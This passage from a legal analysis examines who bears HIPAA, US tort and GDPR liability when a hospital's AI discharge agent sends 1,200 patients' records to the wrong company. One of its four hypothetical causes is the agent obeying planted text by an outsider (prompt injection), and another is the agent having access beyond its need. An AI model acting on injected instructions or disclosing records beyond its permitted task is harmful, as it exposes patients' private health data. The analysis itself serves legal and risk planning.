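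Two versions of the fine-tuner's contract show the difference. In the first, the hospital subscribes to a standard product. It can change some settings, but the fine-tuner decides how the matching step works and updates it for all customers at once, so the fine-tuner is probably an independent contractor. In the second, the fine-tuner's staff run the discharge service for the hospital, and the hospital's discharge manager can tell them at any time to stop using a provider or change how they rank candidates. The fine-tuner is then probably the hospital's legal agent, and HHS could penalise the hospital for the fine-tuner's bad match even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong.

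AI agents complicate HHS's test, which concerns control of the business associate's conduct, because hospital staff can give the software instructions in ordinary English all day. Staff who do this are probably better seen as operating a product, as they would a spreadsheet, than as directing the company that made it, though a regulator might call it control over the fine-tuner's work. The distinction is less clear when the fine-tuner's engineers rewrite the agent's standing instructions each week at the hospital's request.

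A contractor that acts carelessly can still be acting within the scope of its agency. In its commentary, HHS considers a business associate that discloses too much information against the hospital's clear instructions, and concludes that the hospital would probably still be liable. A contractor that acts only for its own benefit, for instance by selling the records, would be outside the scope.

### Is an agent's message a "disclosure"?

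A hospital facing a penalty might argue that it disclosed nothing, because no person there decided to send the records. The best support for this argument is *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*, which the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decided in January 2021.

The case arose from a laptop stolen from a researcher's home and two lost USB drives, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Vacates Civil Money Penalty* (2021). HHS fined the cancer centre $4,348,000. When the centre challenged the fine in court, HHS conceded that it could not defend more than $450,000, according to Justia's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. United States Department* (2021). The court then threw out the whole penalty as arbitrary, capricious and contrary to law.

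Part of the dispute was over the word "disclosure", which the regulation defines as the "release, transfer, provision of access to, or divulging" of information, by any means, outside the organisation that holds it. The administrative law judge who first heard the case had reasoned that M.D. Anderson "released" the data by losing control of them, whether or not any outsider saw them. Covington's *M.D. Anderson Wins Appeal Over $4.3 Million HIPAA Penalty* (2021) explains that the Fifth Circuit disagreed because the verbs in the definition suggest an affirmative act rather than a passive loss. The court also required HHS to prove that someone outside the organisation had received the information.

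Receipt should be easy to prove in the discharge example, because the messaging service's logs would show the delivery and the outside company has the files. The dispute would be about the affirmative act.

The hospital could argue that it committed no such act, because nobody on its staff chose the recipient, wrote the message or knew about it. *What Does the Fifth Circuit's Vacating of HHS HIPAA Fines Mean* (2021), a post on a site that tracks data breaches, raises the possibility that misconfiguring a server may not count either, since an error does not look like an affirmative act to disclose information. A hospital that gave its agent too many permissions could call that the same kind of error. Under cause 4, where an outsider took the records by trickery, it could go further and compare itself to M.D. Anderson after the laptop theft.

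HHS could argue persuasively that the hospital "transferred" the records in the ordinary sense of the word, because its own system selected all 1,200, attached them to messages and sent them, whereas a thief took M.D. Anderson's laptop. The hospital had also deployed the agent to send records to outside companies without a person approving each message. If a disclosure required a human decision, a hospital could avoid the rule by automating its correspondence, and an automatic fax to a wrong number would not count as a disclosure.

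The planted text in cause 4 strengthens the hospital's argument, but probably not enough. If a caller tricks a clerk into sending out a patient's file, the clerk has still transferred it. The hospital might object that a clerk is a person whose acts the law attributes to the hospital, and that software is not. But if software cannot act in law, the natural conclusion is that the organisation running it sent the data. The hospital's argument would be stronger for a misconfigured server than for any of the four causes, because the server leaves data exposed until someone takes them.

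No court appears to have decided the point for an AI agent, and the Fifth Circuit's reading binds only courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A hospital in Pennsylvania could cite that reading, but another court could reject it. In a passage that Dissent (2021) reproduced in *The M.D. Anderson Case and the Future of HIPAA Enforcement*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove thought the court had found real flaws in HHS's approach but that parts of the opinion were overreaching and unrealistic.

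Even if the hospital won this argument, it would still have to notify patients, because a breach includes unauthorised acquisition and access as well as disclosure. HHS could also pursue it for poor security without proving any disclosure. M.D. Anderson also defeated a security charge, because the encryption provision requires only "a mechanism" and the centre had one, although staff had not used it on the missing devices. A hospital with an unrestricted agent would find it harder to use that defence, because the duty to control access requires it to admit only people and programs with access rights.

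### How large the penalties are

The penalty depends mainly on how blameworthy the organisation was. These are the amounts after HHS's inflation adjustment of January 2026:

| Level of fault | Penalty per violation | Yearly cap for violations of the same provision |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not have known with reasonable diligence | $145 to $73,011 | $36,505 |
| Reasonable cause: knew or should have known, but without wilful neglect | $1,461 to $73,011 | $146,053 |
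| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 | $365,052 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 to $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

The lower caps in the first three rows come from an enforcement policy that HHS announced in 2019. The regulation still sets the highest cap for every level.

The caps can greatly reduce the penalty when many patients are involved. If HHS found reasonable cause and counted one violation for each of the 1,200 patients, the minimum penalty would be 1,200 × $1,461, or about $1.75 million, but the cap would reduce it to $146,053. HHS can apply a separate cap to each provision and each year, so a hospital that also neglected its risk analysis and access controls for two years could owe several times that amount.

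What the hospital knew beforehand could put it in a higher penalty tier. Few respondents in the Imprivata survey thought their existing access systems could handle agents without changes. If an executive shares that doubt, records it in a risk analysis and launches the agent anyway, HHS has evidence of at least reasonable cause, and perhaps of wilful neglect. Good preparation can reduce the penalty. Under a 2021 amendment, HHS must consider an organisation's recognised security practices when it sets a penalty, according to the HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*. An organisation can also avoid a penalty if it did not act with wilful neglect and fixed the problem within 30 days.

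HHS has so far shown more interest in ransomware than in AI. It lists press releases for six HIPAA settlements that its Office for Civil Rights announced between April and July 2026. All six followed ransomware investigations, and none of the headlines mentioned AI. Hospitals and vendors therefore have little basis for predicting how the office would divide blame for an agent's mistake.

Congress told HHS in 2009 to write a rule within three years for sharing penalty money with people harmed by violations. HHS now plans to propose one in November 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in July 2026 that HHS would first have to decide who counts as harmed and how much they should receive.

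### Rules that are about to change

HHS published its long-delayed revision of the Privacy Rule in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Pennic (2026) reported in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that covered entities get another 180 days to comply, with extra time to amend some business associate agreements. This puts the compliance date at 19 July 2027.

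Most of the revision concerns patients' access to their own records, but one new provision affects discharge agents. 45 CFR 164.506(c)(6) lets covered entities send PHI without the patient's authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations and providers of home and community-based services, in order to coordinate an individual's care. In *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, a newsletter for investors, Gayed (2026) considers it the most overlooked part of the rule and says the legal position was ambiguous before.

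With this permission, a hospital could more confidently let its agent write to a meals charity or a housing agency. The agent would then have more possible recipients, many with no HIPAA duties of their own. The permission probably does not excuse a wrong match, because a home-care company with no part in a patient's care is not coordinating that care, even if it belongs to a permitted category. A hospital might still try the argument in cause 1 if the company in the old note had once looked after the patient.

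HHS proposed revising the Security Rule in January 2025 and expected to finish in May 2026, but now projects final action in July 2027 (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). The proposal would end the distinction between required and addressable measures. Hospitals would have to keep an inventory of their technology, test their defences against intrusion every year, and get written proof at least every 12 months that business associates have certain safeguards in place. An inventory could reveal agents that staff had deployed without approval. Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts, so a hospital deploying an agent now should plan around the existing rule.

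### The four causes under HIPAA

Whichever of the four causes applies, the hospital must carry out or obtain the risk assessment and make sure patients hear about any breach. The table shows who could face a penalty, assuming the fine-tuner, the model developer and the tool provider all handle PHI on their own servers and have BAAs.

| Cause | Most exposed to a penalty | Who else could face one |
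|---|---|---|
| 1. The hospital gave the agent too much access | The hospital, for poor access controls, an inadequate risk analysis and the disclosure itself | The fine-tuner, if its product demanded access it did not need or it ignored an obvious risk |
| 2. The fine-tuner's product matched the wrong recipient | The fine-tuner, for a disclosure its BAA did not allow | The hospital, if the fine-tuner is its legal agent or if it failed to assess the product's risks |
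| 3. The tool provider misrouted the referrals | The tool provider, for the disclosure and for poor security | The fine-tuner, if the tool provider is its legal agent; the hospital, if the agency extends up to it |
| 4. The model obeyed planted text | The hospital and the fine-tuner, each for its own failure to guard against a known threat | The outsider, by prosecution; the model developer, if it neglected its own security duties |

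The model developer faces the least risk under HIPAA, even in cause 4 and when it hosts the model. Its servers returned text to the fine-tuner's software, which was entitled to receive it, and that software then called the messaging tool. HHS would struggle to treat this as a disclosure by the developer to the outside company. It would need to show that the developer broke some other duty, for example by leaving a weakness it should have found in its own risk analysis.

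The table also changes if the fine-tuner installs its product on the hospital's machines and keeps no access to patient data. The fine-tuner is then probably not a business associate, so under cause 2 HHS could pursue only the hospital, even though the same company made the same matching error.

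## What can patients claim in American courts, and against whom?

HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so the 1,200 patients in the discharge example would have to rely mainly on state law. State law can reach companies that HIPAA does not, such as a fine-tuner that never handles PHI but built its product carelessly. In most of these claims, though, patients must prove that the disclosure harmed them, which HHS does not have to do.

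### Claims against the hospital

Patients usually claim negligence, which means showing that the hospital owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused a loss. HIPAA can help show that the hospital fell short, because many state courts accept its rules as evidence of what a careful hospital would do. Connecticut's Supreme Court took this view in 2014 in *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics and Gynecology*, in which a clinic had answered a subpoena by mailing a woman's medical file to a court without telling her. Under cause 1, the patients' lawyers could point to the Security Rule's access control requirement and ask why the agent could open every record in the hospital.

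Patients can also sue for breach of confidence. Ohio's Supreme Court recognised this claim in 1999 in *Biddle v. Warren General Hospital*, after a hospital gave patients' registration forms to its law firm without the patients' consent. The court added that an outsider who knowingly induces a hospital to disclose patient information can be liable too. Patients could use this rule against whoever planted the text in cause 4, if they could find that person. Courts often reject these claims when hackers stole the data, because the defendant did not disclose anything. That defence is weaker for a hospital whose own agent sent the records, for the reasons that apply to the word "disclosure" under HIPAA.

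Third, patients can claim breach of an implied contract, arguing that they gave the hospital their details in return for care and a promise, often in a privacy notice, to keep those details safe. Some courts dismiss these claims because the hospital only promised to do what the law already required.

Some state statutes make suing easier. California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) lets a patient recover $1,000 for a negligent release of medical information without proving any loss. For 1,200 patients, that comes to $1.2 million. If each patient could recover only $100 in proven expenses, the total would be $120,000, which might not cover the cost of the lawsuit.

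California's appeal courts have narrowed the CMIA considerably. In 2014 one dismissed a claim against Sutter Health, a hospital system, over a stolen computer that held the records of about four million patients. The potential damages were about $4 billion, but the patients had not alleged that anyone had looked at the records. In 2022 another court refused to let patients of Muir Medical Group sue as a class, because each would have to prove that someone had viewed their information. The patients in the discharge example would therefore need evidence of what the outside company did with the files.

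Washington allows claims against providers for negligent disclosure even when the disclosure is not a reportable breach under HIPAA, according to Schoolcraft and colleagues. A hospital there could correctly decide that it need not notify anyone and still be sued.

### Standing and proof of loss

A federal court can hear a claim for damages only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete harm, a requirement known as standing. In the leading case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses, and the Supreme Court held that these people had standing to claim damages. The other 6,332 did not, because an error in a file that nobody outside the company had received did not harm them, and a risk of future harm was not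 enough.

The discharge patients resemble the 1,853, since their records went to an outsider. The Court also named disclosure of private information as a harm that courts have traditionally recognised. But it noted that older cases on publication generally required someone to have read the document, not merely processed it. Under causes 2 and 3, the hospital could argue that the wrong company deleted the files unopened. Courts have not settled whether it counts as reading or processing if the recipient's own AI agent opened and sorted the referrals before any employee saw them.

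Some federal courts require that information reach more than one outside reader before a person can sue over its disclosure. In *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection and Management Services* (2022), a debt collector had sent details of a man's debt for his son's medical treatment to a company that printed its letters. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, found that the man had no standing to sue because the information had not reached the public. A hospital in those states could make the same argument about a referral sent to one wrong home-care company.

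Courts have ruled both ways on standing in AI cases. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, found that routine tracking of a website visitor did not support standing because it had not collected embarrassing or otherwise private information. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that defendants in AI privacy cases will now lead with this point. But in August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee found a sufficient injury in the recording and retention of private conversations by Otter.ai, a note-taking service, as MLex (2026) reported in *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*. Diagnoses and medication lists are plainly private, so *Popa* should be less of an obstacle for the discharge patients than *Hunstein*.

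Lacking standing in federal court need not end a case, because state courts set their own standing rules. If the hospital had moved the case from state court to federal court, the federal court would have to send it back. The patients would still need to prove a loss for most claims. A patient whose employer learned of her psychiatric diagnosis and fired her has clearly suffered one. Courts disagree about whether distress, time spent on precautions and fear of identity theft count as losses, and most of the 1,200 patients may have no others.

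### Does a vendor owe patients a duty of care?

Patients sue vendors directly. After a database of patient and staff information from Catholic Health, a hospital network in Buffalo, became publicly accessible, two proposed class actions named the network's AI vendor, Serviceaide. The exposure affected more than 480,000 people, and the claims included negligence, breach of implied contract and invasion of privacy, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The suits led to a settlement, which does not establish that a vendor owes patients a duty.

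The best argument that hospitals have a duty to take reasonable care of patients' data comes from a case about a hospital's employees. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers had stolen the personal details of about 62,000 current and former UPMC employees. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that UPMC owed the employees this duty because it had collected and stored their data in a way that created the risk of theft. The hackers' crime did not remove the duty, and the employees could claim for purely financial losses, which negligence law in some states does not allow.

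A fine-tuner or tool provider that stores patient records creates a similar risk, so a Pennsylvania court could extend *Dittman* to it fairly easily. The extension is harder when the product runs on the hospital's machines, and patients would then have to rely on the more general rule that a company providing a service to one party can owe a duty of care to others whom the service is meant to protect. That rule could reasonably apply to a product that decides where medical records go, since sending a record to the wrong place injures the patient before it injures the hospital.

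The model developer is further removed from the disclosure. Under cause 4, patients could cite published tests to show that the developer could have foreseen prompt injection, but the developer would answer that the fine-tuner chose the software and the hospital chose what the agent could access. The developer of an open-weight model may not know that the hospital uses it.

### AI vendors as eavesdroppers

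Under California law, patients can bring a claim against an AI vendor even if no message was misdirected. The state's Invasion of Privacy Act forbids outsiders to listen to a confidential conversation, or to read messages in transit, without the consent of everyone involved. Damages are at least $5,000 per violation, even without proof of loss, according to Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025). A party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it, so vendors argue that they are merely a tool of the business the customer called, like its tape recorder.

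Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument on 10 February 2025 in *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about a Google service that businesses use to handle customer calls. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that she applied a "capability test", under which a vendor is an outsider if it could use the conversations for its own benefit, whether or not it does. According to Pearl Cohen's *Google May Be Unlawfully Eavesdropping with AI According to Federal Court*, the court's evidence of capability was that Google's terms let it train AI on the data with the client's approval.

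In August 2025 another judge of the same court allowed a similar claim to proceed against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes orders for Domino's. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) draws on a similar ruling about software that analysed calls to VITAS Healthcare. The order also shows how a vendor can get such a claim dismissed. A claim over Kaiser's online chat failed at first because the plaintiffs had not shown that Salesforce, the chat vendor, could use the messages for anything except passing them to Kaiser. The claim survived once the plaintiffs added allegations that Salesforce trained AI models on the messages.

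All of these rulings came before trial, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and proving those allegations is harder. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the plaintiff in *Gutierrez v. Converse* because her evidence showed, at most, that a vendor could read her chat messages, not that it had read them in transit, according to Mayer Brown (2025). *Ambriz* remains unresolved. In September 2026 Google was still asking the court to dismiss a third amended complaint about its call service, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026).

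Federal wiretap law has been less predictable. In January 2026, an Illinois federal court dismissed a case about AI transcription of calls to dental clinics because listening to the calls was part of the ordinary business of RingCentral, the phone provider (Farley and Saladrigas, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, 2026). In the Otter case, however, the federal wiretap claims survived along with the Californian ones. The plaintiffs there alleged that Otter had kept conversations and used them to develop its own AI (Baird Holm, *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, 2026).

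Hospitals now face the same claims over AI note-taking. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego after reading in his medical notes that he had agreed to be recorded, though he says nobody mentioned a recording. The lawsuit alleges that Abridge's app sent audio from the exam room to the company's servers, where employees could review it, KPBS (2025) reported. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) brings similar claims against Sutter Health and Memorial Health Services. Two more suits were reported in November 2026. O'Brien (2026) described one in Pittsburgh under Pennsylvania's wiretap law in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*. The other is against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, which strongly disputes the allegations, according to Van Alstin in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train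 AI model*.

The Sutter suit names the health systems as defendants but not the vendor, Abridge, HIPAA Journal reported. California's statute permits this because it also covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs" an eavesdropper. So a hospital may have to pay damages even if the suit treats the vendor as the eavesdropper.

None of the four causes in the discharge example fits this law well, because an agent that opens a stored record is not listening to a conversation. But if the agent phoned each of the 1,200 patients after discharge, and the fine-tuner could use the calls to improve its product, the patients could claim $6 million in California even if every referral had reached the right nurse. The fine-tuner would have a better defence if a BAA barred it from using the calls for itself. That might not be enough, since Pearl Cohen reads *Ambriz* as covering vendors that are technically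 able to exploit the data, even where a contract restricts them.

### Vendors as the hospital's legal agents

*Mobley v. Workday* involves a different argument, that a vendor is answerable because a customer delegated a decision to it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. He sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination. In July 2024 Judge Lin, who also decided *Ambriz*, let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent. According to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*, she reasoned that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A spreadsheet that filtered applicants by age on an employer's orders would not make its vendor an agent.

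In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed a nationwide group of older applicants to join the case, and Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. In June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's objections to the amended claims (Fellows 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). The following month she refused Workday an early appeal on part of the age discrimination claim (Mealey's 2026, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*). The court has not issued a final judgment on whether Workday discriminated or was in fact an agent.

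Chang's proposed test is how much of the decision the customer has handed over. A fine-tuner whose product picks the home-care company looks like Workday, even if a nurse must approve each choice but almost never changes one. A messaging service that delivers to the address it receives looks more like the spreadsheet. Chang also argues that a developer that only publishes a model's weights is not an agent, because no one has agreed to have it act for them.

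For patients, though, *Mobley* is useful mainly by analogy, because the employment statutes expressly make "any agent" of an employer liable and the laws that patients use have no such general rule. A negligent fine-tuner is liable for its own carelessness whether or not it is an agent. Agency matters more when patients want to hold the hospital liable for the fine-tuner's mistake. As under HIPAA, the result usually depends on the hospital's right to control the contractor's work, but as Chang notes, some courts require more control to hold the hospital liable than to find agency alone. Hospitals can also be liable when patients reasonably believed that a contractor was part of the hospital, as courts have often held for emergency doctors. Patients could make that argument about a discharge agent that writes under the hospital's name.

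### Is the software a product?

Strict product liability would spare patients from proving that a vendor was careless, because a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the product causes. Courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical goods, and vendors argue that it does not apply to them because software is a service or a model's output is speech.

The most cited ruling against AI developers came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit brought by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after using a chatbot. A federal court in Florida treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims based on defects in the app, but not for claims based on the ideas or expressions in it. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, which left open the wider question of whether AI software counts as a product, according to McGuireWoods.

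California courts may be the next to decide whether product liability law covers chatbots. An order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brings lawsuits against OpenAI before one court, and National Law Review lists strict liability, negligence and failure to warn among the theories in these cases. In a separate suit over a man's suicide, Google argued in May that a chatbot's outputs change too much to suit product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). Plaintiffs can sometimes win without product liability. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, although the court had declined to extend product liability to the companies (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*).

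The distinction in *Garcia* between product defects and ideas or expression would favour the discharge patients, because a step that confuses two home-care companies is a defect in how the product works. The type of harm is the larger obstacle. Strict product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property, so a patient whose only complaint is that a stranger has her diagnosis would probably lose even if the court called the agent a product.

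A misdirected referral can also cause physical harm. Under cause 2, the right home-care company never receives the referral for the woman with the new hip. If no nurse comes and she falls, her injury is the kind that product liability covers. Her claim against the fine-tuner could be worth far more than many other patients' privacy claims, though it would arise from the missed visit, not the disclosure.

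### State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

State attorneys general can sue on behalf of residents without showing that each patient lost money. Under HIPAA they can recover $100 per violation, up to $25,000 a year for violations of the same provision. They usually add claims under state consumer protection or data security laws, which can carry larger penalties.

States have pursued vendors as well as hospitals. In 2019, 16 states settled with Medical Informatics Engineering, a records software company, for $900,000 after a breach affecting 3.9 million people. Texas settled in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI that summarised patients' records to at least four hospitals. The state alleged that the company had made misleading claims about its product's error rate. The settlement included no fine, but it shows that a fine-tuner can be liable for its advertising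 before any data are disclosed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its main statute generally excludes nonprofits, and most American hospitals are nonprofit or public, so the agency is more likely to pursue the fine-tuner, the tool provider or the model developer than the hospital. It could act against a fine-tuner that is outside HIPAA, for example for advertising protection against prompt injection that it never built. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder to win refunds for consumers. Companies still sometimes agree to pay, as BetterHelp, an online counselling service, did in 2023. It provided $7.8 million for customers after the FTC accused it of sharing their health data with advertisers.

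### Which patients' claims fit which cause

The table assumes that the patients can show standing and a loss, or can use a statute with fixed damages.

| Cause | Strongest claims | Least settled point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The hospital gave the agent too much access | Against the hospital: negligence, breach of confidence and any state medical privacy statute | Whether a recipient chosen by software counts as the hospital's own disclosure |
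| 2. The fine-tuner's product matched the wrong recipient | Against the fine-tuner: negligence. Against the hospital: negligence in choosing or supervising the product | Whether the fine-tuner owes a duty to patients whose data it never held, and whether its software is a product |
| 3. The tool provider misrouted the referrals | Against the tool provider: negligence | Whether the hospital or fine-tuner must answer for an independent company's mistake |
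| 4. The model obeyed planted text | Against the outsider: inducing the disclosure. Against the hospital and fine-tuner: negligence in guarding against a known attack | Whether a model developer owes patients any duty to make its model resist such text |

The breach notification letter may name only the hospital, so patients will often sue only the hospital at first. They may not learn which company built the matching step until the hospital hands over its contracts and logs, and by then the deadline for suing that company may be close.

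## Who is the controller and who is a processor under the GDPR?

If the hospital in the discharge example were in an EU country, its duties would come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR covers almost anyone who handles personal data, and their duties depend on whether they are a controller or a processor. A controller is the person or body that decides the purposes and means of the processing, meaning why and how the data is used. People or bodies that make those decisions together are joint controllers. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf.

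"Processing" means any operation on personal data, automated or not, and expressly includes disclosure by transmission. The agent therefore processes personal data when it opens a record, saves a note or sends a referral. A European hospital would gain little from arguing that it disclosed nothing because no employee chose to send the records.

### Why the contract does not settle the roles

Companies usually write their roles into a contract, but regulators look at what each company does with the data. In October 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined Poste Italiane, the post office, €48,000 over the privacy notice for loans sold at its counters. Poste and the lender, Deutsche Bank, had each appointed the other as its processor. The authority found that both used applicants' data for their own purposes, which made them both controllers (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000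 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice*). Because of the mistake, the notice did not tell applicants that their data went to Deutsche Bank.

In a September 2026 case, the Italian data protection authority treated IQVIA, a health data company, as the controller of a database on about one million patients of 800 Italian general practitioners, and fined it €7 million. IQVIA used the database for studies, some of them commissioned by drug companies. If IQVIA wants to continue, one option is to appoint the doctors as its processors, according to *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. That would reverse the roles most people would expect. By the same reasoning, a hospital that collected records for a fine-tuner's research database could be the fine-tuner's processor for that database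 while remaining the controller of the data it uses for its patients' care.

### The Lithuanian app with no contract

In *Case C‑683/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how far a public health body can disclaim responsibility for software built for it. The Court's interpretation of the GDPR binds courts in every member state.

On 24 March 2020, Lithuania's health minister told the director of the National Public Health Centre to acquire an IT system for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. Three days later, someone claiming to represent the centre emailed a company called IT sprendimai sėkmei (ITSS) to say that the centre had chosen it to build an app. This person later emailed ITSS about various aspects of the app, copying the director. Other employees of the centre wrote to ITSS about the wording of the questions the app would ask.

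The app appeared in Google's store on 4 April and in Apple's two days later. Its privacy policy listed both ITSS and the centre as controllers. By 26 May, when the app stopped operating, 3,802 people had used it and entered details such as their names, addresses, ID numbers and locations. The centre never signed a contract. On 15 May it asked ITSS to remove all mention of it from the app, and on 4 June it cancelled the purchase because it lacked the money.

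Lithuania's data protection inspectorate fined the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000 as joint controllers. The centre challenged the decision in a Vilnius court, arguing that ITSS was the only controller. ITSS replied that it was only a processor acting on the centre's instructions. The Vilnius court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

The Court of Justice asked whether the centre had actually influenced the purposes and means of the processing for its own ends, and concluded that, in principle, it had. The centre had commissioned the app to help manage the pandemic, expected it to collect personal data and helped decide which questions it would include. The centre could be a controller even though it had never handled the data, signed a contract, bought the app or authorised its release. Being named in the privacy policy would support treating the centre as a controller only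 if it had expressly or implicitly agreed to be named.

The centre could avoid being treated as a controller by showing that it had expressly objected before ITSS released the app. The Court left the Vilnius judges to decide whether it had. The request of 15 May would not be enough, because it came almost six weeks after the release.

The Court also held that joint controllers need no formal agreement to share control. Each only has to make decisions that complement the other's and tangibly affect the purposes and means of the processing. They need not be equally responsible, and a party can be a joint controller without ever having had access to the data.

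The facts resemble an informal pilot of a hospital agent. Suppose a start-up builds a discharge agent for a hospital, and the discharge manager emails the start-up changes to the rules the agent uses to choose a home-care company. The hospital is probably a controller for the pilot even if its purchasing department never signs anything. This applies even if the hospital calls the pilot a test, because the Court held that testing software on real personal data is processing. The hospital could avoid being a controller for the pilot by testing the agent on invented patient records.

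### Where the parties in the discharge example fall

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) on 18 February 2026. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, described it as the first guidance this detailed on agents from a European authority. The guidance treats an agent as a means of processing, like any other system an organisation uses. Since a controller decides the means of processing, a hospital that chooses an agent is acting as a controller.

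The AEPD determines another company's role by starting with the role that company would have if the hospital did the same work without an agent. The hospital must then check whether the agent's components send data anywhere else, document the data flows, and identify the role of every outside party in them.

For the discharge example, this method gives the following results:

| Party | Usual role | What would change it |
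|---|---|---|
| Deploying hospital | Controller | It could be a processor for data it collects purely for another body's purposes |
| Fine-tuner | Processor, if it hosts the product or can see the records | It has no role if the product runs on the hospital's machines and it has no access; it is a controller for any use of its own |
| Model developer | Sub-processor (a processor's own contractor) if it hosts the model for the fine-tuner; processor if it works directly for the hospital | It has no role if it only supplies the model's weights; it is a controller if it trains on the records for its own ends |
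| Tool provider | Processor or sub-processor, because it receives the referrals | It is a controller if it analyses the messages for its own business |
| Clinician | No separate role, because the clinician acts under the hospital's authority | A clinician who takes records for private purposes can become a controller |
| The right home-care company | Separate controller, because it uses the referral to provide its own care | It could be a processor if it only carried out the hospital's instructions |
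| The outside company | Controller, once it decides to keep or use the files | It avoids most of the role by deleting them promptly |

One task can involve several kinds of relationship. If the agent looks up a pharmacy's opening hours without revealing anything about a person, the pharmacy has no role under the GDPR. If the agent sends a patient's notes to an outside translation service, that service is a processor. The AEPD also gives the example of a health facility whose agent sends treatment costs to a patient's insurer. It concludes that the facility and the insurer are both controllers, without considering the agent.

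An agent can also involve companies that nobody planned for. The AEPD warns that an agent might accept a contract or give consent on someone's behalf, by mistake or because of an attack. Unless the hospital limits which services the agent can reach, a map of data flows made only at launch may therefore be inaccurate a month later.

### Companies that use the data for themselves

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the rules by deciding the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. If the model developer hosts the model and keeps the referrals to train its next one, it is using them for its own purposes, so it needs its own legal basis and owes patients a controller's duties. If the hospital agreed to this use in the contract, it would also have to justify handing over the data.

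The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), which Ireland's Data Protection Commission issued on 4 December, reports that several global technology companies had planned to train models on private messages reached through agents and similar tools. They promised not to after the regulator objected, and some also made commitments on sensitive data, which includes health information. The statement concerns people who connect agents to their own accounts, and it does not discuss who is a controller. A hospital should still check whether its supplier's terms allow training on referrals.

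A developer that only publishes a model's weights is normally neither controller nor processor for the hospital's use of them. The AEPD sees no need to analyse further how responsibility is divided between organisations when an agent runs entirely on the controller's own systems. The developer has duties over any personal data it used to train the model. Several organisations may have helped to collect those data, and the EDPB's consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), calls for a case-by-case analysis of their roles. But if the hospital downloads the model and the agent later follows a planted instruction, the GDPR gives regulators little basis for acting against the developer. A recital in the preamble only encourages the makers of products to take data protection into account.

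### What the hospital must do about its suppliers

Four articles of the GDPR set most of the hospital's duties.

Article 24 requires a controller to take measures that match the risks to people and be able to show that it complies. The AEPD considers that adding an agent changes the nature of the processing, so the hospital must assess the risks again even if it has arranged discharges for decades. Large-scale use of health data normally requires a formal data protection impact assessment, although the AEPD does not think every agent needs one.

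Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default, which means the hospital must by default process only the data necessary for each purpose. Unlike HIPAA's minimum necessary rule, this duty has no exemption for treatment. An agent that sends a visiting nurse the whole record could therefore put the hospital in breach, even though the nurse was the right recipient.

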